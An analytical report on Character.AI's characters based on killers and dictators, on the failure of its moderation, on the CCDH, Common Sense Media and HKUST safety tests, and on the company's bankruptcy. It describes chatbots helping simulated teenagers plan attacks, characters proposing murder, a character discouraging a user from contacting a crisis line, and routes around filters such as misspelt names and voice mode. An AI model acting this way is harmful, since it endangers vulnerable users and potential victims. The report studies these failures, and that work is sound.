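In 2023 a newspaper reported on fascist characters on the platform, many based on Adolf Hitler and Saddam Hussein, and Character.AI removed the ones in the article. In 2025 the American non-profit Common Sense Media reviewed the platform for families, and its *AI Risk Assessment* described similar characters as "not difficult to find".

The review gives no figure for this, but Graphika's search of five character platforms in January 2025 found six characters of Hitler in total, or about one per site. Such characters can be rare and still easy to find, because a user who types a dictator's name needs only one match.

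Graphika also noticed that the Hitler characters imitated his way of speaking and shared messages in line with his ideology. Most of the mass shooter characters seemed to exist for erotic role-play, with the killings as a backstory. A ban on promoting extremism therefore fits a typical Hitler character better than a typical school shooter character. Character.AI had little excuse for overlooking characters of a kind it had already removed.

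Misspelt names are one way around a platform's controls. Enthusiasts also browse outside catalogues of its characters, which accept search terms that the platform itself may block. Blocking a word in the platform's own search is therefore less effective than deleting the character.

### Killers under their own names in March 2026

Many creators on Character.AI did not disguise their characters' names. In March 2026, Futurism ran a quick keyword search and found characters of at least 11 real attackers without having to trick the site's filters. Four of the 11 were killers whose characters it had already reported in December 2024.

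One of the characters imitated the man who carried out the February 2025 shooting at an adult education centre in Sweden. A user must therefore have made it after the company's January 2025 statement, in which it promised regularly expanded blocklists. The other characters could have been left over from 2024, but the company's checks on new characters evidently missed this one.

A single account had 24 characters based on real killers, all with the killers' names and pictures. It closely resembled the account from December 2024, which had more than 20 characters, but Futurism does not say whether they were the same. Either the company had left that account open for 15 months after deactivating three of its characters, or a second user had built a similar collection without being stopped.

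The profiles still read like fan fiction. One described a Columbine attacker as "full of love", and another presented a school shooter as "caring, sweet and violent". Some of the characters had thousands of interactions, more than is typical on the site but far fewer than the 157,400 chats with the Columbine character that the homepage recommended in 2024. The audience may have shrunk, or the characters may have been newer.

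According to Futurism, CNN also found several characters styled after school shooters during its own investigation, including one of the Uvalde attacker that used his mirror selfie. Since two newsrooms found such characters, the ones Futurism found are unlikely to have been a few rare failures.

Futurism's article does not give the age on the account its reporters used, so it is not evidence that the restriction on under-18s had failed. The article mentions no new characters of murdered children, but it does not say whether the reporters looked for any. Character.AI did not immediately respond when the reporters asked what was preventing it from removing the characters based on killers.

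### How characters answered talk of violence

Common Sense Media also tested replies, using accounts modelled on teenagers and adults. Most characters steered conversations about violence in a positive direction, at least at first. But when a tester asked whether murder was always bad, one character said it depended on the circumstances, proposed killing a man called Geoffrey and asked for ideas on how to do it. When a tester described an abusive father, another character threatened "extreme measures" against the father.

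The most worrying result involved the site's voice mode. When a tester asked how to make an incendiary weapon, the filter on written replies blocked the request, but after the tester switched to voice, the character explained the process in detail. Some testers found that voice mode seemed to remove the protections for teenagers altogether. The review presents these conversations as examples and gives no failure rate, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards failed.

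CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, measured how often chatbots help users plan violent attacks. CCDH published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. The scenarios included planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings.

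Character.AI assisted with requests about targets and weapons 83.3% of the time, according to CNN figures reported by Futurism. Gizmodo reports one result for Anthropic's chatbot Claude as 49 out of 72. If every chatbot gave 72 responses, Character.AI assisted in 60 of its 72, and the test produced 720 responses in all.

Two other chatbots were more willing to assist than Character.AI, which Futurism called "the worst offender". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports assistance rates of 100% for Perplexity and 97% for Meta AI. Claude was the only chatbot that reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. It did so in 76% of its responses, so a chatbot could often detect what these users were planning.

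The researchers called Character.AI "uniquely unsafe" because it actively encouraged violence in seven cases. MobileSyrup quotes two of them. In one, a character suggested beating up a leading US senator. In the other, a character told a user who was sick of bullies to beat them up, and added a wink. Both replies are irresponsible, especially to a 13-year-old, but neither encourages mass killing.

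### What the CCDH test can and cannot show

According to Gizmodo, the researchers tested Gojo Satoru, a playful and extremely powerful sorcerer from a Japanese manga series. The 83.3% figure therefore doesn't measure how school-shooter characters behave. Those characters might behave worse, because their profiles are about killers, or better, because many creators recast them as gentle companions.

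The choice of Gojo also makes the result more troubling because a profile of a manga hero does not promote real violence, so a moderator would have no reason to remove it under the violence rules. Deleting every killer character on the site would not solve this problem, because the company's model produced the encouragement, much as it had produced the recruitment pitch in Hall's test two years earlier.

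Gizmodo called the results "eyebrow-raising" but fairly objected that they seemed "limited in their scope and statistical rigor". Even if the 72 responses were independent, the character's true rate of helping could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 90%. The real uncertainty is greater because the responses were not fully independent. They all came from the same character and probably included several responses to each scenario. The test is still good evidence that this character usually helped. But Character.AI hosts millions of characters, so results from one manga hero are weak evidence about the site's average.

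The researchers counted some information as assistance even though it is easy to find with a search engine, such as the location of a public building. That may partly explain the 100% for Perplexity, which is built around web search. But the researchers had given each chatbot a reason to suspect an attack, and an ordinary search engine has much less of that context. A response that is harmless to give most users can be dangerous to give someone who has just hinted at a plan.

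In the test, the researchers posed as boys in the United States and Ireland, according to LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Character.AI's minimum age in Ireland is 16, and it had promised to end open-ended chats for all under-18s by 25 November 2025. If the researchers registered a 13-year-old in Ireland, or had open-ended chats from a child's account after that date, the site should have stopped them. If they tested Character.AI only from American accounts and before the deadline, the test doesn't show whether the new restriction worked.

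MobileSyrup reports that, in response to the test, Meta told CNN it had put a "fix" in place, and Microsoft said new safety features had improved its Copilot chatbot's responses. Measuring how much these changes helped would require repeating the test.

Character.AI displays a disclaimer under every chat telling users to treat everything a character says as fiction, but Common Sense Media's testers soon stopped noticing it. Even when users do notice it, the disclaimer offers little protection if a character gives accurate information about a target, because that information is just as useful to an attacker when it comes from a fictional character.

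### A broader test of character platforms

*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, a study by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), covered 100 popular and 100 random characters on each of 16 platforms, or 3,200 in total. Its 5,000 questions covered 16 categories of risk, including violence, self-harm and bias.

On average, 65.1% of the responses were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for the baseline general-purpose language models. The characters refused fewer than 12% of the questions. These figures combine all 16 categories, so they do not measure violence alone. They are also averages across the platforms, so Character.AI's own rate could be much higher or lower.

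The study makes it less likely that Gojo was an unusual case, since it found unsafe replies across thousands of characters. But it partly conflicts with the CCDH test, in which two general-purpose chatbots assisted more often than Character.AI. The difference may come from the questions asked or the general-purpose models chosen. The larger study is better evidence on whether character platforms are generally less safe, while the CCDH test is more informative about whether chatbots help plan attacks and gives a result for Character.AI itself.

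The researchers suggest that platforms record how safe each character is, show this in search results and let users choose the level of safety they want. They do not conclude that every character should be as cautious as an ordinary assistant. Users expect a fictional villain to be menacing, and having the villain recite safety guidelines spoils the story. Strict moderation also limits what creators can make.

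They also showed that a program could predict whether a character was less safe than its platform's average. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. The platforms could probably do better, because they can read a creator's full definition of a character, which other users cannot see. But the same score would not apply to finding a few dozen forbidden characters among hundreds of thousands, which is much harder than comparing characters with an average.

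Letting users choose a safety level is reasonable for horror stories and villains, but it works poorly for a person considering an attack, who might well choose the character least likely to object. A better compromise would be to let characters stay menacing within a story but have them drop the role when a user appears to be planning real violence, since preventing harm matters more than continuing the story.

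### The charge that the company only reacted

In October 2026, Dupré (2026) looked back on two years of Futurism's reporting in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. Dupré called the company's moderation "extraordinarily flawed" and attributed this to its "deeply reactive approach" to safety. The article's examples include suicide-themed characters, one of which discouraged a reporter from contacting a real crisis line.

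The verdict fits the company's handling of characters based on killers and dictators. It removed examples after reporters pointed them out, and other people later found similar characters with simple searches. Reactive moderation is also especially unsuited to this material, because most people who open a school-shooter character presumably went looking for one and have little reason to report it. The people most likely to object, such as bereaved families, may never see it.

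"Reactive" is a less fair description of the company's safety work as a whole. Character.AI told eSafety that it regularly red-teamed all the models behind its service, meaning that people deliberately searched for inputs that would produce harmful or unwanted responses. It said it retrained its filters and updated its safety policies when this revealed weaknesses. Ending open-ended chats for under-18s also went much further than deleting the characters listed in a reporter's email, even though it followed lawsuits and bad press.

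These are the company's own descriptions, given in answer to questions that did not cover violence. The regulator acknowledged that a substantial share of Character.AI's staff worked on trust and safety, but considered their number limited for a service with so many users. Red-teaming could help with the kind of replies that CCDH received, but someone would also have to search for profiles to find and remove a killer's.

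Twenty-one American prosecutors called on Character.AI and other AI companies on December 3 to do more to prevent gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They want chatbots to enter a "crisis protocol" when a user who is interested in firearms shows signs of violent or suicidal intent. They don't want the user to be able to cancel it by calling the conversation role-play. They also want people to review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams.

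The point about role-play matters more for Character.AI than for most of the others, because nearly every conversation on its site is role-play from the start. The protocol would have to distinguish a user writing a crime story from one describing a plan, and it would sometimes interrupt someone who is only writing fiction. That seems acceptable if the trigger is narrow enough. However, the letters are requests and do not bind the companies. Also, the Character.AI case they cite is a suicide, not an attack on other people.

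### Bankruptcy and the proposed sale

Dupré reports that Character.AI had by then already filed for bankruptcy, in October, under Chapter 11 of American law. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts or sells its business.

The starting bid was $10 million for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories, according to Brinsa's post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* on the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly. The bidder's deal depended on transferring those records without asking users again. If the sale also includes the existing characters, the buyer will acquire any that still portray killers.
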